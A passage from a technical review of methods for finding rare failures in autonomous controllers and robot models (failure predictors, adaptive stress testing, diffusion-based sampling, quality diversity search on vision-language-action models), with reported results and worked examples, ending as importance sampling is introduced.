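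The percentages in the leaves are higher than the true failure rates because the evolutionary search targets severe collisions. A tester can estimate the true rate for a leaf by running a few hundred new conditions drawn at random from inside it.

Trees also describe slanted boundaries poorly, because each condition involves only one parameter. Nine rectangles inside the gripper's region A can cover at most 90% of it, whereas y > x + 0.5 describes it exactly. Logistic regression can follow a slanted line because it combines several parameters. Aliashrafi Jodat uses it as an alternative to trees for choosing new tests near the border between passes and failures.

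Pocket B is a square, so a tree could describe it exactly with four conditions. But Ben Abdessalem and colleagues stop splitting when a leaf would contain too few runs, to keep the tree from fitting chance results. One or two failures in Pocket B might therefore not get their own leaf.

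## Searching for rare failures with adversaries and failure predictors

A boundary search needs some failures to learn from, or at least a score that drops as a failure gets closer, and a well-trained controller may provide neither. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested learned controllers that keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes, more than it took to train the controller.

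Standard optimisers don't help much here. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of random conditions, keeps the worst-scoring tenth, fits a new distribution to them and draws the next batch from it. A batch of 10,000 humanoid episodes has a 91% chance of containing no falls. If the only score is pass or fail, all the episodes in such a batch tie, so the method keeps an arbitrary tenth and the next batch is no more likely to contain a fall. Surrogate models have the same problem, because one trained only on passes will predict passes everywhere.

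### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, got their failures from earlier versions of the same controller. Half-trained controllers fail often, and the training run has already paid for those episodes. The method works like this:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition ξ and whether it ended in failure. Also record the version θ of the controller, meaning how far training had got and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions.
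2. Discard the beginning of training, when the controller fails very frequently.
3. Train a neural network f(ξ, θ) on the rest to predict the probability of failure.
4. Draw n new conditions at random and run the finished controller only under the one with the highest predicted probability.
5. Repeat step 4 with new draws until the controller fails.

The method assumes that old and new versions fail under similar conditions. In the ideal case, f(ξ, θ) = g(ξ) · h(θ), where g measures how hard the condition is and h measures how weak the version is. The ranking in step 4 then depends only on g, which the network can learn from the weak versions, so it doesn't matter if the network badly overestimates how often the finished controller fails.

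Suppose the gripper's operator has banned all loads in region A, so the only failures left are in pocket B. A random test hits B about once in 2,200 runs. If an earlier version of the controller failed throughout a square of side 0.1 around B, the training records would contain many more failures there, and a tester who sampled only that square would hit B once in 25 runs.

Uesato and colleagues tested five learned controllers on each of two tasks. In one, a car drives around a track whose shape depends on 12 numbers, and hitting a wall is a failure. In the other, the humanoid starts from a random standing pose. The table gives medians:

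| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes per failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes per failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time per failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time per failure with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

If the tester wants only one failure and counts the time to train the predictor, the savings shrink to 27-fold and 61-fold. The number of candidates in step 4 also matters. With 1,000 per run instead of 10,000, the humanoid search took a median of 173 episodes.

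A simpler method reruns the finished controller under every condition in which it failed during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five controllers. That controller had learned to handle the poses from which it fell during training, but still fell from others. So the predictor's advantage comes from generalising to new conditions near the old failures.

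### When old failures mislead

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished controller's failures are unlike the earlier ones. For instance, if pocket B appeared only in the last stage of the gripper's training, the records would show passes there, and the predictor would steer the search away from it.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how failures change during training by taking the training records of a learned controller that parks a car and rerunning 4,547 of the conditions with the finished version. Of the recorded failures, 71 had become passes, and 20 recorded passes had become failures. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. These figures imply that about 60% of the old failures had disappeared, and that about 30% of the finished controller's failures were in conditions it had once passed. Some of the changes may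 be due to chance, since training adds randomness to the controller's actions. Even so, old failures are a useful guide to where this controller fails, but a poor substitute for running the finished version.

Later tools also learn from training records but search more thoroughly. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaces the random candidates with an optimiser. Its tool, Indago, starts from a condition such as the layout of a car park, finds the parameter that most influences the predicted failure probability, and changes it. It rejects impossible layouts, such as one with a car already in the target space. On three learned controllers for parking, walking and driving, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were 78% more diverse on average.

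Some of Indago's searches start from recorded failures, so they can return conditions that the tester already has. Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures. Their own tool, DreamTest, also uses the step-by-step records that Indago ignores. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold, including the controller's next action and whether the episode is about to end. For each candidate condition, the model imagines K episodes and computes the score

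s(ξ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ qₖₜ · yₖₜ,

where qₖₜ is the predicted probability that imagined episode k ends at step t, and yₖₜ is the predicted chance that such an ending would be a failure. With the same number of real simulations, DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best alternative in parking, 22% more for a humanoid and 79% more in driving. All three controllers were learned.

### Adaptive stress testing

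Failure predictors select only an episode's starting conditions, but some failures require a particular sequence of gusts, sensor errors or moves by other road users. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to create an adversary that selects this sequence.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. At each step, the adversary observes the state s of the simulation and chooses a disturbance x. It then receives a reward:

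- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is how likely the disturbance is in that state
- R_E at the end if the controller has failed, where R_E is zero or a positive constant
- −d at the end if it has not, where d is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward is higher for more likely sequences. If R_E is far enough above −d, the adversary does best by first causing a failure and then finding a more likely way to cause it. The miss distance helps early in training because it distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful episode.

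For example, suppose the strength of a gust follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Compared with still air, a gust of one standard deviation lasting 50 steps lowers the adversary's total reward by 25, and a one-step gust of five standard deviations lowers it by 12.5. If either would knock a robot over, the adversary should learn to use the one-step gust.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its logic comes from numerical optimisation, so it is not a learned controller in the usual sense. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A failure meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because the adversary could not see the software's internal state, it chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of manoeuvres.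 A seed always produces the same manoeuvre, so the search could replay any promising sequence and try a different ending.

The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these exposed a design problem. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, so all three could receive instructions to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on a fix.

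Many of the other failures were far-fetched. In some, a pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider these sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic. If p(x | s) is unrealistic, the "most likely failure" can be unrealistic too.

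The method can also compare two systems by running them side by side and rewarding the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether retraining a learned controller had introduced new failures.

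There is less evidence from learned controllers. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe how to test a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, with the adversary pushing the cart at each step, but they give no results for this test. They also warn that the search can converge on a failure that is only locally optimal.

A search usually takes thousands of episodes, which is slow in a detailed simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first find a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator. They then start episodes in the detailed simulator just before the end of that failure, and move the starting point back each time the adversary succeeds. If the adversary fails from five starting points in a row, they reject the original failure as a product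 of the fast simulator. They tested a hand-written driving controller approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the two simulators differed only in the length of a time step, the method needed 15,230 detailed steps instead of 44,800. It also needed 25,600 steps in the fast simulator, so the overall saving is large only if those steps are much faster to run.

### Mode collapse and diffusion-based failure sampling

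Once an adversary can reliably cause one kind of failure, finding another kind adds little to its reward. It may then produce hundreds of variations on a single failure mode. This is called mode collapse, and a high failure rate can easily hide it.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to avoid this by learning the whole distribution of failures. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Here each sample is a full sequence of disturbances. Every simulated run has a safety margin r, such as the smallest distance between two cars, and the controller fails when r drops to r_fail. The algorithm is as follows:

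1. Draw sequences from their ordinary distribution p(x), simulate them and record the margins.
2. Set a threshold at the α quantile of the margins. With α = 0.3, 30% of the runs have a margin at or below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on all of these runs, so that it can generate a sequence for any requested margin.
4. Request margins spread evenly between r_fail and the threshold, and simulate the sequences that the model generates.
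5. Lower the threshold to the α quantile of the new margins. Retrain the model on all the runs so far that were at or below the previous threshold.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches r_fail.

By then, at least a share α of the latest runs are failures.

Delecki and colleagues compared their method with adaptive stress testing and with a version of the cross-entropy method that uses two bell curves. All the controllers were hand-written. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 true failures of each controller by random simulation and counted the share that had a generated sample close by. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core. The table shows the two hardest problems, the lander and an F-16's system for avoiding the ground, averaged over five searches:

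| | Lander: failure rate | Lander: coverage | F-16: failure rate | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 66.7% | 87.6% | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 3.1% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | not measured | 42.4% | 34.1% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused the most failures but covered only 3% of the true ones, a clear case of mode collapse. Its F-16 result is an average over searches that varied widely, so some of them probably found no failures.

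The diffusion model still depends on what the early rounds find. In the gripper example, about four of 10,000 uniform draws land in pocket B and 1,250 in region A, so the model would have a few examples from B to imitate. If B were a hundred times smaller, the first round would have only a 4% chance of hitting it. If it missed, later rounds would follow the shrinking margin towards A.

### A commercial truck planner

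In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics tried both methods on Torc's commercial planner, which decides where a truck should drive. The planner is not learned. It generates possible paths, selects among them with a hierarchy of rules, and then uses numerical optimisation to adjust the chosen path for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides.

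In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each step, the search adds an error to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance. Lengthwise, for example, the standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 metres for a vehicle x metres ahead, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues chose this noise as an upper limit on sensor error, rather than measuring it on real sensors, so that any sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the tests suggest.

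The adversary's reward was log p at each step and 0 for a collision. An episode without a collision ended with a penalty of 5,000, plus 1,000 times the smallest distance between the vehicles. Each method trained for 1,000 episodes, and Warner and colleagues then evaluated it on 300 more:

| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
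| Collision rate | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, so the planner's collision rate under this noise is below about 0.15%. A simple hand-written driver model crashed in 40.1% of its random runs, so the scenario is not easy. Diffusion-based sampling caused only nine collisions, but its collision rate was still at least 20 times the highest plausible rate for random simulation.

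The two methods' collision rates differ so much because the adversary learned one effective pattern of errors and repeated it, while the diffusion model started by imitating ordinary noise and moved only gradually towards dangerous sequences. The adversary's pattern worked just as well when Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away, causing a collision in all 200 runs. Most of the noise the diffusion model generated was harmless, but the noise that did cause collisions was about as likely as the noise in an ordinary random run.

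Adaptive stress testing therefore did badly by its own standard, because its reward is higher for likelier failures and it missed likelier ones that clearly existed. Warner and colleagues noticed one reason, which is that the adversary first added unnecessary errors to the right when the collisions needed errors to the left. The gap in log-probability may be somewhat exaggerated, however, because the sum stops at the collision, so an early crash scores better.

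The low rate for diffusion-based sampling also reflects Warner and colleagues' small simulation budget. Delecki and colleagues ran a hundred times as many simulations, 100,000 for each of their harder problems. Warner and colleagues set α to 0.3, so under the original stopping rule their search would have continued until at least 30% of a batch were collisions. They say their simulation environment limited training time.

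Warner and colleagues report that the nine collisions had more varied causes than the adversary's, but nine is too few to say much about variety. The coverage figures for the lander and the F-16 are stronger evidence. Warner and colleagues also used K-means to group 300 of the adversary's collisions by noise pattern, and found three clusters. K-means produces as many clusters as the user requests, so these aren't necessarily three failure modes. However, each cluster's average pattern caused collisions again when replayed, which gives an engineer specific noise patterns to investigate.

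Diffusion-based sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues class four of the collisions as physically unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s², and attribute the other five to the planner. On average, the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions too. They do not give the same breakdown for adaptive stress testing, so it is unclear how many of its 284 collisions any planner could have avoided.

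### Adversaries that drive

Unavoidable collisions are a bigger problem when the adversary controls another car, because it can swerve into the tested car. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by calculating at each step whether the tested car could still escape by braking or steering. The adversary learns to increase the risk of a crash while escape is possible, and to back off when escape is about to become impossible.

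Ruan and colleagues tested three learned controllers in eight traffic situations. Their adversary caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method, and made fewer physically impossible demands. These rates are high partly because the controllers are crude. Each receives only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether there is a vehicle ahead, so it cannot directly detect a car approaching from the side.

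Two learned driving systems with much richer inputs did better. In 100 left-turn scenarios that Ruan and colleagues had generated against a different driver, the two systems crashed in 15% and 16% of runs, compared with 0% and 4% in scenarios from an older method. After one of the simple controllers had trained on avoidable crashes, its collision rate on new routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%.

Reinforcement learning is not always the best way to find such crashes. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, presented at the AAMAS conference, compared it with the cross-entropy method. The adversary drives in front of several cars and succeeds if it makes them crash into each other while staying safe itself. The cars use adaptive cruise control and a lane-changing rule, both hand-written. The table gives the average number of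 successes in 1,000 runs:

| | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single lane | 528 | 104 |
| Several lanes | 118 | 155 |

Chang and colleagues suggest that the single-lane scenario suited the cross-entropy method because the method started from a template of how the adversary should drive. The learned adversary had no template and controlled its own steering and acceleration. With several lanes, the learned adversary found about a third more crashes than the cross-entropy method, but each run took 7.2 seconds instead of 2.2. In the same computing time, the cross-entropy method would therefore have found about two and a half times as many crashes as the learned adversary.

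The results on variety are also mixed. Chang and colleagues measured how evenly the crashes were spread over features such as which cars collided and how hard the adversary braked or steered. Reinforcement learning did better on both measures in a single lane, but on only one with several lanes. Its crashes also involved slightly more normal driving by the adversary, although the difference was well within the variation between runs. Unlike the reward in adaptive stress testing, theirs has no term for likelihood, so training did not push the adversary towards manoeuvres a real driver might make.

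## Searching for many different failures at once

Quality diversity search avoids mode collapse by keeping the worst condition it finds in each cell of a grid, instead of only the worst condition overall. To make the grid, the tester picks a few descriptors, which are measurable features of a condition or of what the controller does in it, and divides their ranges into cells.

### A grid of worst cases

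The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. They wrote it to find good designs, such as the fastest robot of each height and weight. A tester reverses the score, so that a high value means a bad result:

1. Run the controller under some random conditions. Record the descriptors and the score of each run.
2. Put each condition in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several land in the same cell, keep only the one with the highest score.
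3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its condition.
4. Run the controller under the copy. If the matching cell is empty or holds a lower score, store the copy there.
5. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The filled grid is called the archive. An altered copy often lands in a different cell from the original, so each stored condition can lead to new ones. The random choice in step 3 is hard to improve on. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tried favouring the archive members with the traits most associated with long-lasting offspring. A moderate preference made no difference, and a strong one gave worse results.

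Take the gripper again, with friction and load as descriptors and four bands of each. Let the score be (y − x + 1)/2, which rises as the box gets heavier or more slippery and passes 0.75 at the edge of region A. Any drop in pocket B scores 0.80. The table shows the highest possible score in each cell, with failures in bold:

| | Friction 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
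| Load 0.75–1 | **1.00** | **0.88** | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Load 0.5–0.75 | **0.88** | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Load 0.25–0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| Load 0–0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

A search that only maximises the score ends in the top-left cell, with many variations on the heaviest and most slippery box. If it reaches B on the way, it moves on, because B scores 0.80 and the top-left cell reaches 1.00. MAP-Elites keeps B because nothing else in that cell scores above 0.38.

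A run still has to land in B first. B takes up only 0.64% of its cell, and the scores of successful lifts in that cell rise towards the corner at (0.75, 0.5), away from B. The grid therefore keeps a rare failure once a run has found it, but does little to help the run find it.

The choice of descriptors determines which failures count as different. If the only descriptor were the colour of the box, which has no effect on the gripper, every cell would hold the same heavy, slippery box in a different colour. Even with friction and load as descriptors, the number of failing cells differs from the number of failure modes, because A fills three cells and B fills one.

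This example is easier than most because the descriptors are parameters, so a tester could sample from each cell in turn. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary in such cases. MAP-Elites is useful when nobody knows in advance which settings will produce a given value of a descriptor, such as how far the box tilts in the gripper.

Later versions make better-informed changes than the random ones in step 3. In a review, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) describes a method that rewards each candidate for how much it improves its cell:

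Δ = (candidate's score) − (score already in the cell, or 0 if the cell is empty).

The optimiser CMA-ES draws candidates from a multidimensional bell curve and shifts the curve towards those with the highest Δ. In the gripper's grid, a drop in B that raises the score from 0.35 to 0.80 has a Δ of 0.45. A slightly heavier box that raises the top-left cell from 0.98 to 0.99 has a Δ of only 0.01.

### Early tests on robots that help people

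In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) applied MAP-Elites to a robot arm that helps a joystick user reach a bottle. The arm's hand-written controller guesses which bottle the user wants and moves towards it. The score was the time the arm took, up to a limit of 10 seconds. In one experiment, the descriptors were the distance between two bottles and how far the simulated user strayed from a straight path.

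With 10,000 scenarios per search, MAP-Elites filled 63.0% of the cells, uniform sampling 48.4%, and a search for the slowest runs 38.9%. Replacing the straying distance with an estimate of how rationally the user behaved changed these figures to 62.8%, 22.3% and 24.8%. The percentages include cells where the arm succeeded, so they do not measure coverage of the failure region.

Sampling the parameters uniformly does badly because it samples the descriptors very unevenly. The simulated user's path has five random disturbances of up to 5 cm each, and all five must be small for the path to be nearly straight. The chance of a total deviation below 1 cm is about one in 19,000.

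The most surprising failure was in that corner of the grid. When one bottle stood close behind the other, the arm stopped at the front bottle even though the user was steering almost perfectly towards the back one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a term in the controller's cost function that favoured the nearest bottle too strongly, and the failure disappeared when they removed the term. Because neither descriptor measured whether the bottles were in line, they suggest adding one that does and searching again. This seems a sensible way to use any first archive.

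Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, in which they ran the quality diversity search on a neural network that predicts a scenario's outcome. They then simulated some of the scenarios the search found and retrained the network on the results. In the joystick task, this method found failures with widely separated objects and a nearly perfect user, where MAP-Elites had found none. The extra computing was worthwhile only in a longer task, in which each simulation took a couple of minutes. The controllers were again hand-written.

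Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the scenarios on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. Other failures turned out to be bugs. For example, small errors in the simulated arm's dimensions left it unable to reach some positions that the real arm could reach.

### Different at first, the same in the end

Descriptors can also come from the controller's behaviour. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers with 5,000 runs per method. For a simulated lunar lander, the descriptors were where it first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, and those failures filled nearly three times as many cells.

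But the final positions of the failing landers were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to the lander touching down in many different places and then hitting the same edge of the landscape. Failures that differ in where the lander first touched down may therefore share a single cause.

On a two-legged walking robot, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, depending on which of four pairs of descriptors it used. A related method, which rewards only new behaviour and ignores the score, found anywhere from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer. With all four pairs, the failures filled about as many cells as those from random testing, so a higher failure count did not mean more kinds of failure.

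### Q-DEG and the edge of competence

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies quality diversity search to VLA models. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 parameters that set the object positions, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the table and of reflections. The instruction stays the same, so a repair step moves the objects as little as possible to make the scene match it. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate, the bowl must end up near the plate.

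Q-DEG derives its descriptors from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes). It records these at the start of each episode, in the last layer before the model produces its actions. There are between 1,024 and 4,096 of them, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces them to two numbers, and a grid of 100 × 100 cells divides the resulting plane. Two conditions therefore count as different if the model's initial activations place them in different cells.

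This saves the tester from guessing which features matter, but it loses a lot of information. The two components account for only about half the variance of the activations, so conditions that differ only in the other half share a cell. The directions of greatest variance also may not be the ones that matter for failure. A new table colour might change the activations more than a shift of the bowl that makes the arm miss. Because the activations come from the start of the episode, they also cannot distinguish failures that begin alike but go wrong differently later.

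Q-DEG runs the model four times under each condition. The score is the share of runs that fail, except that it is 0 if all four fail. If the true failure rate is q, all four runs fail with probability q⁴, so the expected score is

q − q⁴.

This is highest when q is about 0.63 and falls to 0 when q is 1. Q-DEG therefore maps the edge of the model's competence rather than the whole failure region. The gripper always gives the same result at the same settings, so the rule would discard every failure in both A and B. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted successful runs to retrain the model on, and a condition where the model always fails supplies none.

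Four runs give only a rough estimate of where this edge is. A condition with a 90% failure rate scores 0 about two times in three, while one with a 5% failure rate has a 19% chance of producing both a pass and a failure.

With so few runs, the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so many candidates would tie if Q-DEG rewarded only improvements on the worst result in a cell. Instead, it gives each cell a threshold that starts at 0. A candidate earns its score minus the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the threshold then rises a tenth of the way towards it. Three candidates in a row that score 0.75 in the same cell earn 0.75, 0.675 and about 0.61. As the reward gradually shrinks, CMA-ES moves on to less crowded cells.

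### The comparison at 3,200 runs

Zhao and colleagues tested three learned models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on the ten tasks in one LIBERO suite. Each method had 3,200 runs per model, enough for 800 conditions. They counted the usable conditions, in which the model both passed and failed at least once. They measured variety by how much the opening camera images differed.

Sampling near the defaults produced similar-looking conditions, few of which caused failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. A CMA-ES search for the highest failure rate found about as many usable conditions as Q-DEG on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but the CMA-ES conditions clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found more usable conditions than CMA-ES on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail. Of the three methods, Q-DEG found the most varied conditions on every model.

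Uniform sampling over the full ranges yielded an average of 0 usable conditions for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. Most of the other conditions were unusable because the model failed in every run. Failure is normal over much of this parameter space, so the difficult part is finding conditions where the model still sometimes succeeds. The humanoid, by contrast, fell once in 110,000 episodes.

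The archives must also be mostly empty, since 800 conditions can fill at most 8% of 10,000 cells. Mouret and Clune say a cell may be empty either because no condition produces its descriptors or because the search never found one that does. Q-DEG's map does not show which reason applies.

### Retraining on the successful runs

Zhao and colleagues retrained each model on its shortest successful run from each usable condition, plus a tenth of its original training data to limit forgetting. They held back a fifth of each method's conditions for testing. These are the success rates of π0.5, in per cent:

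| Tested on | Original model | Retrained: near-default | Retrained: uniform | Retrained: highest failure rate | Retrained: Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Near-default conditions | 77.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Highest-failure-rate conditions | 55.0 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| Q-DEG conditions | 38.0 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

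The search selected conditions because they caused failures, so the original π0.5's drop in success from 98.4% to 38.0% isn't an estimate of its performance in any realistic setting. Q-DEG also didn't always find the hardest conditions. The original π0-FAST succeeded in 54.8% of runs under Q-DEG's conditions, but in only 27.9% under the conditions found by searching for the highest failure rate.

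Retraining on Q-DEG's conditions gave the best average over the four test sets for all three models. For π0.5, the lead over the search for the highest failure rate was small, 80.9% against 79.1%. The lead was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, whose average rose from 61.4% to 79.2%, against 70.1% for the best alternative. For π0-FAST, success under Q-DEG's own conditions rose only from 54.8% to 56.1%, while success on the default tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%.

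Q-DEG found more usable conditions for π0.5, so some of the benefit there may come from having more training runs and not from their variety. That cannot explain the result for OpenVLA-OFT, where the two searches found similar numbers of usable conditions. Uniform sampling had a modest yield on π0.5, but its retrained model averaged 75.7%, against 68.7% for near-default sampling.

For the trials on a real robot arm, Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of two tasks that involve reaching for a particular bowl. They then retrained it with each method, using 832 simulated runs for the search. The Q-DEG version reached the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often moved repeatedly to the same wrong spot. With 20 trials per model and task, a gap of less than about 30 percentage points between two models could be chance. A trial counted as a success once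 the gripper was around the rim of the bowl, so these results do not cover lifting it.

### Naming the kinds of failure in advance

Some testers list the kinds of variation they want. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the instruction but not the scene. Its method, Q-DIG, has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare words or needless adverbs. A language model that can also read images rewrites an instruction in a chosen style, and another step checks which style the result has. The score is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Like Q-DEG's rule, this is zero when failure is certain, but it peaks at a failure rate of 50%.

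On LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, Q-DIG filled 97% of the style cells, compared with 36% for plain rephrasing and 33% for an earlier search that looked only for failures. This comparison favours Q-DIG, because neither alternative was designed to target those styles. All three sets of instructions were about equally varied by a measure of word overlap, which none of the methods targeted.

Retraining results were mixed too. Retraining OpenVLA-OFT with Q-DIG's instructions raised its average success rate from 76.9% to 82.1%, but retraining it with instructions from the failure-only search raised the rate to 87.3%. On a real arm, one rewording of "push the coke can" cut success from nine trials in ten to none, and retraining with other Q-DIG instructions raised it to seven in ten.

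*RedVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also gets its variety from a list, in this case ten categories of physical danger. It places one hazardous object in the scene and moves it towards the arm's path until the chosen accident happens. Across six learned models, this caused the accident in 65% to 96% of episodes. The search has no archive, so within each category it has no mechanism for favouring a second way of causing the same accident.

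### Variety without a grid

FATE-VLA, which Kanwal and colleagues compared with random sampling, guides its search with a failure predictor instead of cells and retrains the predictor after every run. One version sorts candidate scenes from most to least different from earlier ones and runs the first one predicted to fail. Another uses the weighted score from the section on fitted models and raises the weight on predicted failure from 0 to 0.85 over the 200 runs, so that it explores early and concentrates on likely failures later.

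The table compares random sampling with the sorting version. "Positions" is the share of positions on the table that failing runs covered, and "objects" is the share of the seven objects with at least one failure. All figures are medians over ten searches:

| Model | Failure rate: random | Failure rate: sorting | Positions: random | Positions: sorting | Objects: random | Objects: sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
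| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 71.3% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 95.7% | 84.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 95.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 100% | 100% |

The predictor nearly doubled the number of failures found on GR00T-N1.6, but they covered only slightly more of the table and fewer of the objects. Most of the extra failures probably came from places where random testing already finds some. The weighted version looks like the better choice for this model, because it had a failure rate of 62.8% and still found failures with 97.1% of the objects.

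A high failure rate is easy to achieve with current VLA models. *VLAMotor* (2026), another test generator, made three of them fail in 1,108 of 1,200 tests. The rates from FATE-VLA and Q-DEG are also not comparable, because FATE-VLA runs each scene once and counts every failure, including those that would happen every time, whereas Q-DEG discards any condition in which all four runs fail. Operators need those discarded conditions to know where a robot must not work.

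## Estimating how often a controller fails

A search deliberately looks for failures, so a controller fails more often in the search than in use. Moss and colleagues' learned runway detector failed in more than half of its searched runs, but in an estimated 0.58% of the conditions it encounters in use. To estimate a failure rate from the failures found, a tester needs to know how often the search selects each failing condition and how often that condition occurs in use.

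### Weighting each failure

A tester can estimate the failure probability P_fail, which averages f(ξ) over the operating distribution p(ξ), by drawing conditions from p and counting failures, but it takes about 100 failures to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the estimate. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

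P_fail = ∫ f(ξ) p(ξ) dξ = ∫ f(ξ) · [p(ξ) / q(ξ)] · q(ξ) dξ.

This is the average of f(ξ) · p(ξ)/q(ξ) over draws from q, so N runs give the estimate

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(ξᵢ) yᵢ, with w(ξ) = p(ξ)/q(ξ),

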